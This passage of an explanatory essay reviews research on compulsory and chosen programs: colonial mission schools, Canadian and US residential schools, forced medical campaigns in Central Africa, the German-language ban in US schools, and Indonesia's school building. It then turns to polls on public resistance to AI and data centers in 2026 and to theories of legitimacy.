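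All this favors deciding early, but an early decision can also be wrong. Brasília's planners expected the workers to live in the center, and a sewer network built only for that plan would have missed most of the population. One compromise is to reserve a strip of land for a main sewer and lay the pipe only when people come. Here are some invented costs per household, for a place that has a 40% chance of needing the sewer:

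| Choice today | Cost now | Cost later, if needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the pipe | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Reserve a strip | $10 | $150 | $70 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $300 | $120 |

With these costs, reserving the strip is cheapest if the chance of needing a sewer is between about 7% and 60%. Above that range the city should lay the pipe at once, and below it the city should do nothing. Counting the illness people would suffer while waiting for a late sewer would strengthen the case for building early.

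A reserved strip is useful only if it stays empty, so somebody has to stop families from building on it, perhaps for decades. In a fast-growing city, the families most tempted to build there will usually be those who can't afford a plot elsewhere.

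## Mission schools and boarding schools: chosen and compulsory schooling

Missionaries and officials concentrated on children because they hoped a school could change a child's religion, language and ambitions before the parents' way of life took hold. Schooling is harder to undo than new housing, which a family can sometimes alter or leave, because a child can't repeat their upbringing.

In much of colonial Africa, families sought out mission schools and helped pay for them. In Canada and the United States, governments took many Indigenous children from their families, by force or under threat, and put them in boarding schools.

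### Why African families wanted mission schools

Missions ran most of the schools in sub-Saharan Africa for most of the colonial period, largely because governments preferred not to pay for schools themselves. The missionaries mainly wanted converts, but Meier zu Selhausen (2019) argues in *Missions, Education and Conversion in Colonial Africa* that the schools spread only where Africans wanted them. A man who could read and speak the colonizer's language could earn much more than one who couldn't, in jobs such as clerk or teacher.

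Families and congregations paid fees and gave labor and materials. In Uganda in 1924, fees and church collections brought in twice as much as government grants. Enrollment had little to do with public spending. Malawi's primary enrollment rate was five times Ghana's, though its education budget in 1938 was a fifth the size. Africans also did most of the teaching, often in local languages. Around 1908, Protestant missions had about eight African lay workers for every Western one.

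Still, this choice was limited. Conquest had created the jobs that made schooling worthwhile, and the mission often ran the only school nearby. Parents could refuse the school more easily than they could change it. Some complained that the schools taught too much religion and too little that would help a child find work. They also objected to girls' schooling, which mainly prepared them for marriage and housework.

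Many Muslim families refused mission schooling, which kept their children away from Christian teaching but also from an education that led to government jobs. In northern Nigeria, British governors kept missions out for fear of unrest. In 1938, primary enrollment averaged about 3% in colonies with large Muslim populations and 10% elsewhere.

### What four early schools did in Benin

The best evidence on what colonial schooling did for pupils comes from Benin, then the French colony of Dahomey. Wantchekon, Klašnja and Novta (2015), in *Education and Human Capital Externalities*, traced the first two classes at four schools that opened between 1895 and 1922 in areas with almost no earlier European presence. They compared the pupils with unschooled people of the same age in the same village, and with people in a nearby village without a school. They chose comparison villages 7 to 20 kilometers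 away, too far for a child to walk every day but close enough for the land and people to be similar.

| | Pupils | Unschooled, village with a school | Unschooled, village without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked as a farmer | 14% | 78% | 84% |
| Had running water at home | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Owned a bicycle, motorcycle or car | 48% | 18% | 20% |
| Joined a political party | 43% | 11% | 5% |

Chance seems to have played a large part in where the schools were built. At Zagnanado, two missionaries came up a river and settled on its left bank, and the mission's records contain no reason for preferring that side. It is harder to show that the pupils were chosen by chance. Wantchekon and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded advantage, such as cleverness, would have to raise a child's odds of selection about sevenfold to explain away the result on farming, but only about twofold to explain away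 the result on living standards.

Most of the pupils had died by the time the research began, so the researchers relied on archives and relatives for details of their lives. When they compared informants' accounts, two informants agreed about housing in 79% of cases but about occupation in only half. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 64 percentage points in farming, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

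The pupils' children also did well. The pupils' nieces and nephews did too, partly because educated uncles helped support them, an obligation the researchers call a family tax. Children of unschooled parents also did better if they grew up in a village with a school, but that result depends on only four pairs of villages.

The results from Benin are better evidence for the value of an early colonial education than for the value of letting families choose one. Of the four schools, only Zagnanado was a mission school, and the colonial government ran the other three. Officials and priests picked the first pupils, at a time when a French report described strong local hostility to the colonizers' education. Chiefs were often reluctant to send their own children. Later pupils may also have gained less, since CSAE's *What Schooling Did* suggests that the first ones prospered partly because their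 skills were rare.

### Girls, boys and the missing missions

*Gender and Missionary Influence in Colonial Africa* (Nunn 2012) compares the schooling of present-day Africans across the continent with the locations of colonial missions. Protestant missions were associated with much more schooling for women and very little more for men, while Catholic missions were associated with more schooling only for men. A likely reason is that Protestants thought everyone, including girls, had to be able to read the Bible.

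Yet in census data from Ghana, Senegal, Uganda and Zambia, the literacy gap between men and women widened while mission schools were spreading and narrowed only as states took over the schools. Missions may have reached more girls than other schools did while still teaching boys first.

Becker and Meier zu Selhausen (2025) revisited the question with new data on missions and surveys of about a million people in 28 countries. They too found more equal schooling near old missions, and women there had more say in their households. But the difference between Protestants and Catholics did not explain the pattern, and the gap between men and women in paid work was no smaller there.

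Selection bias is a serious problem for all such comparisons. Missionaries in Ghana first chose places with less malaria, then spread along trade routes and railways and into districts that earned money from cocoa or palm oil.

The maps make this worse, because most studies take their locations from two missionary atlases, published in 1903 and 1925, which leave out more than 90% of the missions in most African countries. For Ghana in 1900, the earlier atlas shows 26 missions, while church returns to the colonial government list 304. The atlases were more likely to include old, central stations where Europeans lived, which were in the most promising places, and the small inland stations that Africans ran are mostly missing. Random omissions would instead tend to hide the effect of missions, because many places that had one would count as places that did not.

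Light at night is a rough measure of a place's wealth. With the adjustments that most studies make, parts of Ghana that had a mission in 1900 were more than twice as bright in 2010 as similar places without one. Fuller adjustments for malaria, transport, crops and population cut the difference to about 13%, and a further adjustment for the type of mission almost eliminates it.

In *Christianization without Economic Development*, Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi (2021) tried six ways of isolating the effect of Ghana's missions and found no link with local economic development, though some of their results suggested gains in schooling. Nunn's estimates of missions' effect on education shrink to about a quarter of their size with better adjustments and newer survey data.

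Selection also affected who lived at a mission. *When selection trumps persistence* uses an 1849 census of mission stations in South Africa's Cape Colony. In 1996, Black and Coloured residents of districts that had a station still had more schooling than those in other districts. But literacy at the stations no longer explained this difference once the researchers accounted for who had settled there.

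The best-supported remaining finding is that schooling changed the lives of the first pupils in Benin. Missions probably also raised education around them, though by less than early studies suggested. There is little good evidence that missions made whole districts richer. A pupil who becomes a clerk may be much better off without making his neighbors more productive, and he may move to the capital.

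In Cameroon, mission schools' effect on religion has outlasted their effect on primary schooling. *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education* compares people on either side of the old border between British and French rule. Britain encouraged mission schools more than France did, and its side gained an early lead in education. The lead in primary schooling faded after France spent more on schools, but people on the British side are still more likely to be Christian.

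### Boarding schools and the power to take children

Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded in 2015 that the government had separated children from their parents mainly to break their link to their culture, not to educate them. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald had said much the same in 1883, when he told the House of Commons that a child who went to school on a reserve was "simply a savage who can read and write".

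That year the government decided to set up three large residential schools, and by 1930 there were 80, according to the TRC. The government also had a material interest in assimilation, because absorbing every Indigenous person into the general population would have left it with no reserves or treaties to honor.

*The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Feir, 2013) describes how the system worked. Churches ran the schools, and the government paid them a grant for each pupil. From 1920, the law required Indigenous children aged 7 to 15 to attend whichever school an official chose. Officers could take a child from home, and parents who resisted risked fines or prison. After 1945, they could also lose a monthly family allowance. About 150,000 children attended in total, some hundreds of kilometers from home.

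Many Indigenous parents wanted their children educated, but few wanted them in residential schools. Some hid their children. Others had little alternative, because a residential school was often the only way to reach high school. Officials also used the schools to house children they considered neglected, though Feir notes that some of them probably came from good homes that officials misunderstood.

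Pupils spent half the day in class and half at work, which was supposed to teach them trades but was often just manual labor. Staff punished many pupils for speaking their own languages. Some staff beat children badly enough to leave permanent scars, or pushed needles into their tongues.

The commission confirmed about 3,200 deaths, mostly from disease, especially tuberculosis. Nobody had recorded the child's name in about a third of these cases, or the cause of death in about half. The true number of deaths is certainly higher, and some estimates exceed 30,000. By 2013 officials expected about 29,000 claims of physical or sexual abuse from former pupils.

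The United States had built the model that Canada copied. From 1893 the US government could withhold food rations from parents who would not send their children. In two reports, published in 2022 and 2024, the Interior Department identified 417 schools the federal government had run or supported between 1819 and 1969. It confirmed that at least 973 children had died at them, and said the actual number was probably higher. It found burial sites at 65 of the schools and described widespread physical and sexual abuse. Schools gave children English names, cut their hair and forbade or discouraged the use of their languages. The reports don't measure how much language loss the schools caused, which would require knowing what would have happened to the languages without the schools.

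### More schooling and less language

Feir tried to answer that kind of question for Canada with a 1991 survey of Indigenous adults in the four western provinces. In a simple comparison, the schools appear bad for employment but, surprisingly, good for culture.

| | Attended | Did not attend | Feir's estimate of the schools' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 48% | 49% | +17 points, among those who reached high school |
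| Had a job | 39% | 49% | +15 points |
| Received government benefits | 37% | 27% | −16 points |
| Took part in traditional activities | 15% | 7% | −10 points |
| Lived in an Indigenous community | 56% | 35% | −16 points |

The last column reverses almost everything in the first two. Former pupils were about ten years older than the others on average, and officials had tended to pick children from poorer and more traditional families. Such children would have been more likely to speak their language as adults, and less likely to have a job, wherever they went to school.

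Feir used an instrumental variable to separate the effect of the schools from the effect of which children attended them. The government began closing residential schools after 1945, but the Catholic Church resisted. Feir reasoned that it resisted less in districts where many of the non-Indigenous residents were Catholic, because it already had other churches and schools there. Attendance fell faster in those districts. Feir could therefore compare older and younger members of the same community, and see whether their jobs and languages differed more where attendance had dropped more.

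The method fails if something else, such as discrimination by employers, was changing at a different pace in more Catholic districts. In a separate check, Feir compared people whose nearest school was open when they were children with people who grew up after it had closed. The openings and closings had almost no effect on non-Indigenous people in the same areas, which suggests that general local changes did not produce the results. But that check would not detect a change in how employers treated Indigenous workers.

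Feir estimates that about 28% of former pupils would have spoken an Indigenous language at home without the schools, compared with the roughly 20% who did. The gains in schooling and work are also large, but they don't mean the schools were good. The usual alternatives were day schools, which the same churches often ran badly, or public schools where teachers might send a child home for being dirty. A decent school near home might have produced equal or larger gains.

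The survey also left out anyone who had died, was in prison or was homeless, so the average earnings of former pupils do not reflect, for example, a child who died of tuberculosis at nine. Feir found no economic gains at the schools with the highest rates of abuse claims, though this result comes from only about 70 people. At one school in one decade, 44% of the pupils later won an abuse claim.

These averages also leave out effects on relatives. Feir reports in *The intergenerational effect of forcible assimilation policy on school performance* that nearly half of First Nations children have a family member who attended a residential school. Relatives in Benin benefited from the pupils' success, but those in Canada may have been harmed, for example when a parent who had grown up in an institution had never seen how a family raises children.

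### Who decides what counts as a benefit

If all of Feir's estimates are exactly right, Macdonald would have counted both the extra jobs and the lost languages as successes, because he wanted Indigenous people to stop living as separate peoples. In 2008 another prime minister, Stephen Harper, apologized for the schools and said that assimilation "has caused great harm, and has no place in our country", as quoted by The BC Review (2021). Better statistics could not settle their disagreement, which was about whether the loss of a language was a harm.

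One answer is to judge a program by the values people held before it began. Planners then cannot defend the program by citing approval that it created. But under this standard, almost any change of values is a harm, including changes people are glad of. Many parents in colonial Africa saw little reason to educate daughters, since few paid jobs were open to women. By those parents' standards at the time, a school that taught girls to want such jobs may have done nothing useful.

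Judging a school by the values its pupils hold afterwards has the opposite fault, since they may approve of it only because it taught them to. But if they condemn it despite that teaching, their condemnation is strong evidence against it. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard from more than 6,000 people, most of them former pupils, and a great many condemned the schools, speaking the language they had been taught there.

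Schools also did not reliably produce the kind of adults they were meant to. Donou Marc, one of the first pupils at Zagnanado, became president of the local traditional court, and a colonial administrator described him as an anti-French provocateur. Some historians argue that residential schools similarly helped produce an educated generation that fought for Indigenous rights. Pupils can evidently stay independent enough for their later opinions to have some value.

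Another approach is to judge the schools by outcomes that both sides would care about, such as whether children survived and whether adults beat or raped them. Even an assimilationist had no reason to want pupils to die of tuberculosis. The boarding schools failed badly by this standard, and we can conclude that without deciding what a language is worth. But the standard doesn't help us judge a school that keeps every child safe while replacing their religion.

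The most useful witnesses may be people who did not attend the schools but saw the results up close. In Benin's school villages, some unschooled parents saw how the pupils' lives turned out and then worked to educate their own children, judging by values the school had not directly taught them. Indigenous parents in Canada also saw graduates come home, and many kept resisting the schools. These judgments are imperfect too, because the parents in Benin were responding to an economy that conquest had reshaped, and a parent's interests can differ from a child's.

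### How much choice explains

The evidence on earnings suggests that schooling could help pupils even when their families had not chosen it. Officials picked the first pupils in Benin, and those pupils prospered. Feir's estimates suggest that compulsory schools in Canada also raised employment. Literacy and a widely spoken language can be valuable even to people who did not choose to learn them.

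Choice probably did more to limit harm. A mission that depended on fees and donated labor had to keep parents reasonably satisfied because they could withdraw their children. Canada's churches competed with one another as Africa's did, but for sites and government grants. Parents who thought their child was in danger could not put pressure on the school by withdrawing the child, and they could be imprisoned for trying to do so.

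But the two systems differed in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the contrast is due to choice. Most African pupils went home in the afternoon. In Benin, no pupil who lived with parents walked more than six kilometers to school. Boarding schools crowded children together, which helped tuberculosis spread, and kept them where their parents could not see how staff treated them. African teachers often shared their pupils' language, while most staff in the Canadian schools tried to stamp out Indigenous languages. Africans were also a majority in their colonies and could compete for new jobs there. Indigenous people in North America were a minority among settlers who wanted their land and often would not hire them.

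The studies also have different comparison groups. Wantchekon and colleagues mostly compare schooling with no schooling, while Feir compares residential schools with the available alternative, usually another school. A larger effect in Benin would therefore not show that its schools were better.

In one comparison, Feir looks only at people who had lived away from their families while at school, some in residential schools and others mostly in foster or boarding homes, many of them white. This helps distinguish the effects of living away from home from the effects of what the schools taught. Residential schooling made little difference to whether people finished high school. Those who had attended residential schools were more likely than the others to speak an Indigenous language as adults, even though the schools punished children for speaking one, perhaps because they had lived among other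 Indigenous children. This suggests that taking children from home did more to destroy languages than the rules against speaking them, though officials did not assign children to the two groups at random.

Most rich countries make children go to school without taking them from their families. A government that wants more children in school can also build schools near them, as Indonesia did on a huge scale in the 1970s. The boarding schools made attendance compulsory and also took children away from home, so parents could neither refuse the school nor watch over their children there.

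To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would need to compare compulsory boarding schools with similar voluntary ones. Canada came closest to offering that comparison after 1965, when Indigenous people began to gain more control over their children's education while some residential schools were still open. But by then some of the schools had become little more than hostels for pupils who took classes elsewhere. Feir excluded communities whose schools closed after 1965 from the main analysis because it was no longer clear what attending a residential school meant.

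## Backlash and lasting distrust

Canada's residential schools achieved part of what the government wanted, since fewer of their pupils spoke an Indigenous language as adults. Other programs caused what researchers call a backlash, leaving people further from the planners' goal than if the planners had done nothing.

Suppose half the families in a district vaccinate their children, and officials launch a campaign to raise the share. If the share stays at 50%, the campaign has simply failed. If some families hide their children when the team comes but think no worse of vaccines afterwards, they have evaded the campaign, much as Tanzanian villagers evaded communal farming. If the campaign puts people off vaccines and the share falls to 40%, it has caused a backlash. There can be a backlash even when the share rises. If it went from 50% to 55% but would have reached 60% without the campaign,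 the campaign put some families off vaccines.

People who resist a program are often reasonable, though the word "backlash" suggests otherwise. A mother who refuses an injection because the last one blinded her neighbor is being sensible. The greater harm may come decades later, if her grandchildren refuse a safe vaccine for the same reason.

### Forced injections in French Central Africa

The French army began its campaigns against sleeping sickness in Cameroon in 1921. In 1927 it extended them to French Equatorial Africa, which covered what are now Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Mobile teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included blood tests and spinal taps. In 1928 alone, the teams in Cameroon examined 663,971 people and judged 17% of them infected.

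One of the first drugs, atoxyl, contained arsenic. The dose that cleared the parasite was close to the dose that killed the patient, and up to 20% of patients went partly or completely blind. The teams gave it even to people not known to be ill. French doctors kept using atoxyl well into the 1930s, about a decade after other colonies had stopped, because it was easy to handle and cost about a seventh as much as the next cheapest drug. Later the teams injected whole villages with Lomidine, which was supposed to prevent the disease but did not. It caused gangrene in some people and killed others, and doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans. The teams also reused needles, and medical researchers have linked the campaigns to the spread of hepatitis C.

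Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, asked whether these visits still affect how people respond to medicine. They digitized hundreds of tables from French military archives to count how many years out of 30 the teams had visited each area. They then used household surveys from 1994 to 2014 to compare areas by the share of nine standard childhood vaccinations that each child under five had received, and by whether people refused a free finger-prick test for anemia or HIV.

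| | Average in the surveys | Effect of 15 years of visits, simple comparison | Effect of 15 years of visits, with an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination index | 53% | −5.8 points | −12.5 points |
| Refused the blood test | 4.8% | +5.4 points | +8.2 points |

The simple comparison adjusts for climate, disease, the slave trade, missions, education and wealth, but it could still have selection bias. For example, if the teams avoided villages that were already hostile to them, the comparison would understate the damage.

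The instrument in the last column is the suitability of the soil for cassava compared with millet. Women soaked cassava in holes along riverbanks, where tsetse flies live. Cassava also yields about four times as many calories per acre as millet, so farmers cleared less land and left more of the bush that shelters the flies. Areas with good cassava soil therefore had more sleeping sickness and received more visits. Lowes and Montero could use the soil to isolate the effect of the visits if it influenced modern attitudes to medicine only through them.

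Cameroon's history made it possible to test this. After the First World War, Britain and France divided the former German colony under a League of Nations mandate, and Britain ran no such campaigns in its part. The southern section of British Cameroon later joined the former French territory in one independent country. Within 50 kilometers of the old border, areas with soil suited to cassava have fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but on the British side such soil has no detectable link with either. This contrast is fairly clear for vaccinations and weaker for refusals.

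The evidence that the campaigns did lasting harm is better than the evidence on how much harm they did. The instrument's estimate for vaccination is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 2, and the estimate shrinks to about 4 points without the adjustments for education and wealth. The estimate for blood tests is more certain, with a margin of about 2 to 14 points, but its size is hard to take literally. The average person in that sample lived in an area that the teams had visited in 42% of the years. At that rate, the estimate implies that the campaigns caused 6.8% of people to refuse, but only 4.8% refused at all.

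The distrust seems to be specific to medicine. In Cameroon and Gabon, people from heavily visited areas trust their neighbors, the police, the courts and traditional leaders about as much as other people do. They are just as likely to have a clinic nearby, but more likely to have gone without treatment in the past year. World Bank health projects also do worse in these areas. An average history of visits is associated with a drop in a project's rating from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory", while projects in other fields show no decline. This comparison covers only 215 projects across all fields.

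Families may have passed the distrust on. The Eton people of Cameroon have a song about how painful the injections were and how the police beat those who were slow to comply. In a 2004 survey of Cameroon, the history of a person's own ethnic group predicted refusals about twice as strongly as the history of other groups nearby. But the data covered only 25 ethnic groups, so the difference could be due to chance.

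This evidence cannot show how much of the damage came from compulsion, because the same villages got the guns, the bad drugs and the dirty needles. A voluntary campaign with atoxyl would also have blinded people, and their families might have been just as bitter. *Historical Experiences and Demand for Health*, Lowes and Montero's summary of their research, warns against aid that is carried out poorly and without local consent. Their evidence supports a warning about the two together, but separating their effects would require studying places where officials forced people to take a drug that worked.

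### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

Deception alone, without force, can damage trust in medicine. In 2011 the CIA organized a vaccination drive in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad as cover to try to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then told people that health workers were American spies and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims.

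Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, in *In vaccines we trust?*, compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist groups. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with weak support (the 10th percentile). Health workers ran vaccination drives just as intensively in both, so the fall seems to have come from parents' refusals rather than a shortage of vaccines. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor. Vaccination fell further among girls than boys, which fits a rumor that the polio vaccine was meant to sterilize girls. Polio also increased, and districts with moderately higher support (one standard deviation) had 0.8 additional cases each, enough to double the average.

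We can't tell from the study what effect the news would have had without the Taliban. Vaccination rates stayed stable where Islamist support was low, which suggests that the ruse alone did little damage there. But the Taliban's story was probably easier to believe because part of it was true. Pakistan's ordinary vaccinators had not deceived anyone, yet parents had no easy way to tell an honest team from one with another purpose.

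### The ban on German in American schools

Before the First World War, Americans generally regarded German immigrants as quick to assimilate, although many of their children studied partly in German. Cincinnati and Indianapolis had bilingual public schools. After the United States entered the war in 1917, German-Americans faced arrests, vandalism and a few lynchings, and 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools over the next six years. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio banned German by name in public, private and church schools. The Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923.

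Supporters of these laws wanted to make the children more American. According to *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), the bans instead strengthened many children's German identity. The figures below come from Fouka's 2016 working paper on the same research, which used a difference-in-differences design. Fouka measured the gap between men young enough to have been in school during the ban and older men, then compared that gap in Indiana and Ohio with the gap in neighboring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law.

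Among men with two German parents, those exposed to the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to have volunteered for the US Army in the Second World War. This is a large effect, since only about 13% of enlisted men from the younger age groups had volunteered. The exposed men were also 7 to 9 points more likely to have a wife of German descent. Their children's names were also more German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

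The evidence is weakest for marriage, where the effect appears only after adjusting for how many potential German partners lived in each state. When Fouka randomly reassigned the ban, an effect at least as large came up 18% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. In national data the effect on marriage was only about 2 points. Random reassignment less often produced effects as large as those found for names and volunteering, but the volunteering data cover only 897 men with two German parents, all of whom had joined the army as either volunteers or draftees.

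Wartime hostility might also have lasted longer in Indiana and Ohio than in the other two states. Fouka considers this unlikely, because Michigan had a similar campaign against German and its failure to pass a ban was largely accidental. Men of Italian parentage, whose families had no comparable network of schools, show no clear effect. The ban did not reduce schooling either, and the affected men had, if anything, slightly more of it.

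Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* summarizes research by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, who found that laws requiring English in schools had almost no average effect on whether immigrant children spoke English, stayed in school or served in the Second World War. The laws did improve English literacy among children in central cities and children whose parents were illiterate or did not speak English. Most of the others were learning English quickly anyway. The ban on German may therefore have alienated some families to bring about a change that was already happening.

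### How parents can cancel out a school

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed a model that explains how a ban can backfire. A child in the model can pick up a trait, such as a sense of being German, in two ways. With probability d, the parents pass it on directly. If they don't, the child copies somebody outside the family, who has the trait with probability q. The chance that the child ends up with the parents' trait is therefore:

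d + (1 − d)q

Suppose parents pass on a German identity directly with probability d = 0.4, and a child who doesn't get it from them picks it up elsewhere with probability q = 0.5. The chance that the child feels German is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If a ban removes German teachers and lessons, cutting q to 0.3, and the parents change nothing, the chance falls to 0.58 and the ban works. But parents can respond by speaking more German at home or sending the child to a German Sunday school. If they raise d above about 0.57, the child becomes more likely to feel German than before the ban.

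Whether parents go that far depends on how hard they were already trying. In a simple version of the model, their effort, d, rises in proportion to the chance that outsiders will lead the child away, which is 1 − q. The ban raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.7, an increase of 40%, so d also rises by 40%. The table shows the results for three invented families.

| Parents' direct influence (d) before the ban | Child feels German, before the ban | After the ban, parents change nothing | After the ban, parents respond |
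|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 58% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 65% | 79% |

The ban works on the first family, the second almost cancels it out, and it backfires on the third. Fouka found a similar split in children's names. Men with two German parents gave their children more German names after the ban, while men with only a German father gave theirs somewhat less German ones. Volunteering fits this pattern less well, because it fell in both groups.

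In Fouka's own version of the model, being German is also more rewarding for a child whose friends feel strongly German. This makes parents' extra effort more effective, so a backlash can happen even if parents start with less influence. The model also predicts a stronger reaction where Germans were a small minority, because parents there could not rely on neighbors to pass on the culture. The effect on first sons' names was indeed larger in such counties, and also where more people belonged to Lutheran churches, which put great weight on teaching in German.

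Other explanations predict some of the same results. For example, children may reject a school that treats people like them as outsiders, whatever their parents do. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) offers more direct evidence on families. It uses changes in church-school and Sunday-school enrollment between 1916 and 1921 to argue that German families made up for what the schools had dropped.

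The formula also suggests why boarding schools could suppress a language when a ban in day schools did not. A child who comes home every afternoon still hears the parents' language, but taking the child away reduces d as well as q.

### Indonesia's state schools and their Islamic rivals

A government can provoke a similar response even if it forces nobody to attend its schools. Between 1973 and 1980, Indonesia's President Suharto used oil money to build up to 61,000 primary schools. The government wanted more children in school and more citizens who spoke the national language and believed in Pancasila, the state's secular ideology. It built many of the schools in areas where Islamic schools had long been common. Some preachers told parents to keep their children away from the new schools, which they called "school in hell".

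Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025), in *Religion, Education, and the State*, combined registers of nearly 380,000 schools with surveys and election results. For six years after a state school opened in a village, new Islamic primary schools appeared at about twice the usual rate. Local Muslims paid for them partly from religious endowments and partly from harvests of rice, the price of which had nearly quadrupled in 1973. The increase was larger in villages with more endowments or more rice.

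The table compares the government's aims with what happened where it built more schools. The numbers are for each additional school per 1,000 children.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.13 more years of schooling |
| Less Islamic schooling | 7% less likely to finish with Islamic primary school, but about 5% more likely to have attended an Islamic school at some level |
| National language spoken at home | No overall change, and a decline among Muslims |
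| Belief in Pancasila | No detectable change |
| Support for the ruling party | Vote share down 2.5 points between 1971 and 1977 |

People who were the right age for the new schools also prayed, fasted and read the Qur'an more than others, scoring about 19% higher on an index of religious practice. They were not noticeably more supportive of Islamic law. New Islamic schools in these areas seem to have taught more religion than older ones, though the evidence is from 2018–19 timetables covering only about a fifth of the schools.

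Some of this came from a shortage of public secondary schools rather than resentment. The government had planned to build secondary schools too, but oil revenue collapsed in the early 1980s. By then, millions of children had finished primary school and wanted to continue, and Islamic schools had places for them. Nearly 80% of the pupils in Islamic secondary schools had come from public primary schools. With more money, the government might have kept many of them in public schools.

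The shortage of secondary schools cannot explain why Islamic primary schools opened so quickly beside new state ones, or why the ruling party lost votes in 1977, when the new schools' pupils were still children. Those facts fit a backlash better. But the election results are weak evidence, because Suharto's elections were not free and the researchers could compare 1977 with only one earlier election in which his party had run.

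The state could push families toward its rivals. In 1982 the government imposed a standard school uniform that in effect banned the Islamic veil in public schools. Girls young enough to be affected became especially likely to attend Islamic secondary schools. Girls whose families insisted on the veil might otherwise have left school altogether, so the Islamic schools may have helped the government meet its own goal of educating more children.

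### When backlash does not come

Many attempts to change a population's identity provoke no backlash, or at least not enough to defeat them. Fouka cites nineteenth-century France, where schools helped turn peasants with many local loyalties into French citizens, and Catalonia, where teaching in Catalan after the Franco dictatorship strengthened Catalan identity. By contrast, Turkey's secular schooling and Prussia's efforts to make minorities German both produced a backlash. Fouka suggests that such programs do better if people can realistically meet the state's demands, gain a lot by doing so and face strict enforcement.

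The second condition also helps explain why many African families wanted mission schools, which led to better jobs. By contrast, villagers who took Lomidine got a painful injection and no protection. In Indonesia, parents used the part of the program they valued and turned to Islamic schools for much of the rest.

Strict enforcement is more doubtful. The sleeping sickness teams enforced their program about as strictly as anyone could, and compliance was high because people had little choice. The refusals that Lowes and Montero measured came generations later, from people who could safely say no. Force can postpone a backlash until after the program's planners have declared success and left. But forced villagization in Tanzania caused no wide backlash against the government that ordered it, so force doesn't always have this effect.

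An organized rival also seems to help turn resentment into action. The Taliban spread the story of the CIA's ruse, Lutheran churches gave German families another place to pass on their culture, and religious endowments paid for Indonesia's new Islamic schools. But Central Africa shows that people can hold on to a grievance without such a rival.

Like the famous failures, these cases show that backlash can happen but not how often it does.

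### Public resistance to AI in 2026

Americans have become warier of AI. In June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about its increasing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew also found that excitement had fallen in every age group. These figures measure dislike or fear of AI, but they don't show how people react when somebody imposes it on them, since a person can worry about a chatbot she has never had to use.

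Data centers come closer to an imposition, because a family can't easily opt out of living near one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults oppose new local data centers, up 12 points from February and March. Broader opinions of AI stayed stable over the same period, so a general turn against AI probably does not explain the rise.

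Estimates of opposition vary by pollster. In early March, Gallup found that about 70% of respondents opposed AI data centers in their area, including 48% of all respondents who were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg found about 49% opposed in roughly the same weeks. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may have raised opposition, or the two polls may have offered different answer choices.

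People may also object to a data center for the same reasons they would object to a large factory. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that opinions of data centers were more negative than positive on the environment and home energy costs, but more positive than negative on their economic effects. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill might still be happy to let an AI system process her tax return.

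None of these polls tests for a backlash, meaning that imposing AI made people less willing to accept it than they would otherwise have been. A government could test this by requiring AI to handle benefit claims in some randomly chosen offices and letting applicants in the others choose whether to use it. A year later, researchers could offer everyone a different AI service that was free, useful and easy to refuse, as the blood test was in Cameroon. If more people refused it where AI had been compulsory, and AI had handled claims equally well in both groups of offices, compulsion would be the likely reason.

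## Legitimacy: being accepted and being entitled to decide

People often go along with decisions they dislike. A shopkeeper who opposed a new tax may pay it anyway because she thinks the town council had the right to impose it. When people accept a government's right to decide, it needs less force and can expect less backlash. But people can be wrong about who has the right to govern them, and governments can influence what they believe.

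### Two senses of legitimacy

An authority is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people under it believe it has the right to decide, and in the normative sense if it has that right. A survey can measure this belief, but establishing the right requires a moral argument.

An authority can be accepted without being entitled to decide, or the reverse. Voters may accept a party that secretly rigged an election, though it has no right to govern. A party that wins fairly has that right, but it lacks acceptance if half the country believes a false rumor of fraud.

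Legitimacy also differs from competence, consent and popularity. A surgeon may know better than anyone which operation a patient needs, but she must get the patient's consent before operating. Consent is one way to gain a right to decide. Few citizens ever consented to their state's rule, yet most accept its authority. Popularity doesn't give a general the right to seize power, and a president who loses it can still have the right to govern until the term ends.

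Philosophers disagree about where the right to decide comes from. Some think it requires consent, or fair procedures that give everyone a say. Others look to results, as Mill did when he defended despotism. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. His view is the most favorable to a capable AI system, but he limited it to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Under this view, an AI system might be entitled to set safe levels of chlorine in drinking water, but not to choose people's religion.

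Experiments can't settle that dispute, but they can show what makes people accept a decision, and whether people care about how it was made as well as the outcome.

### Who decides who is poor

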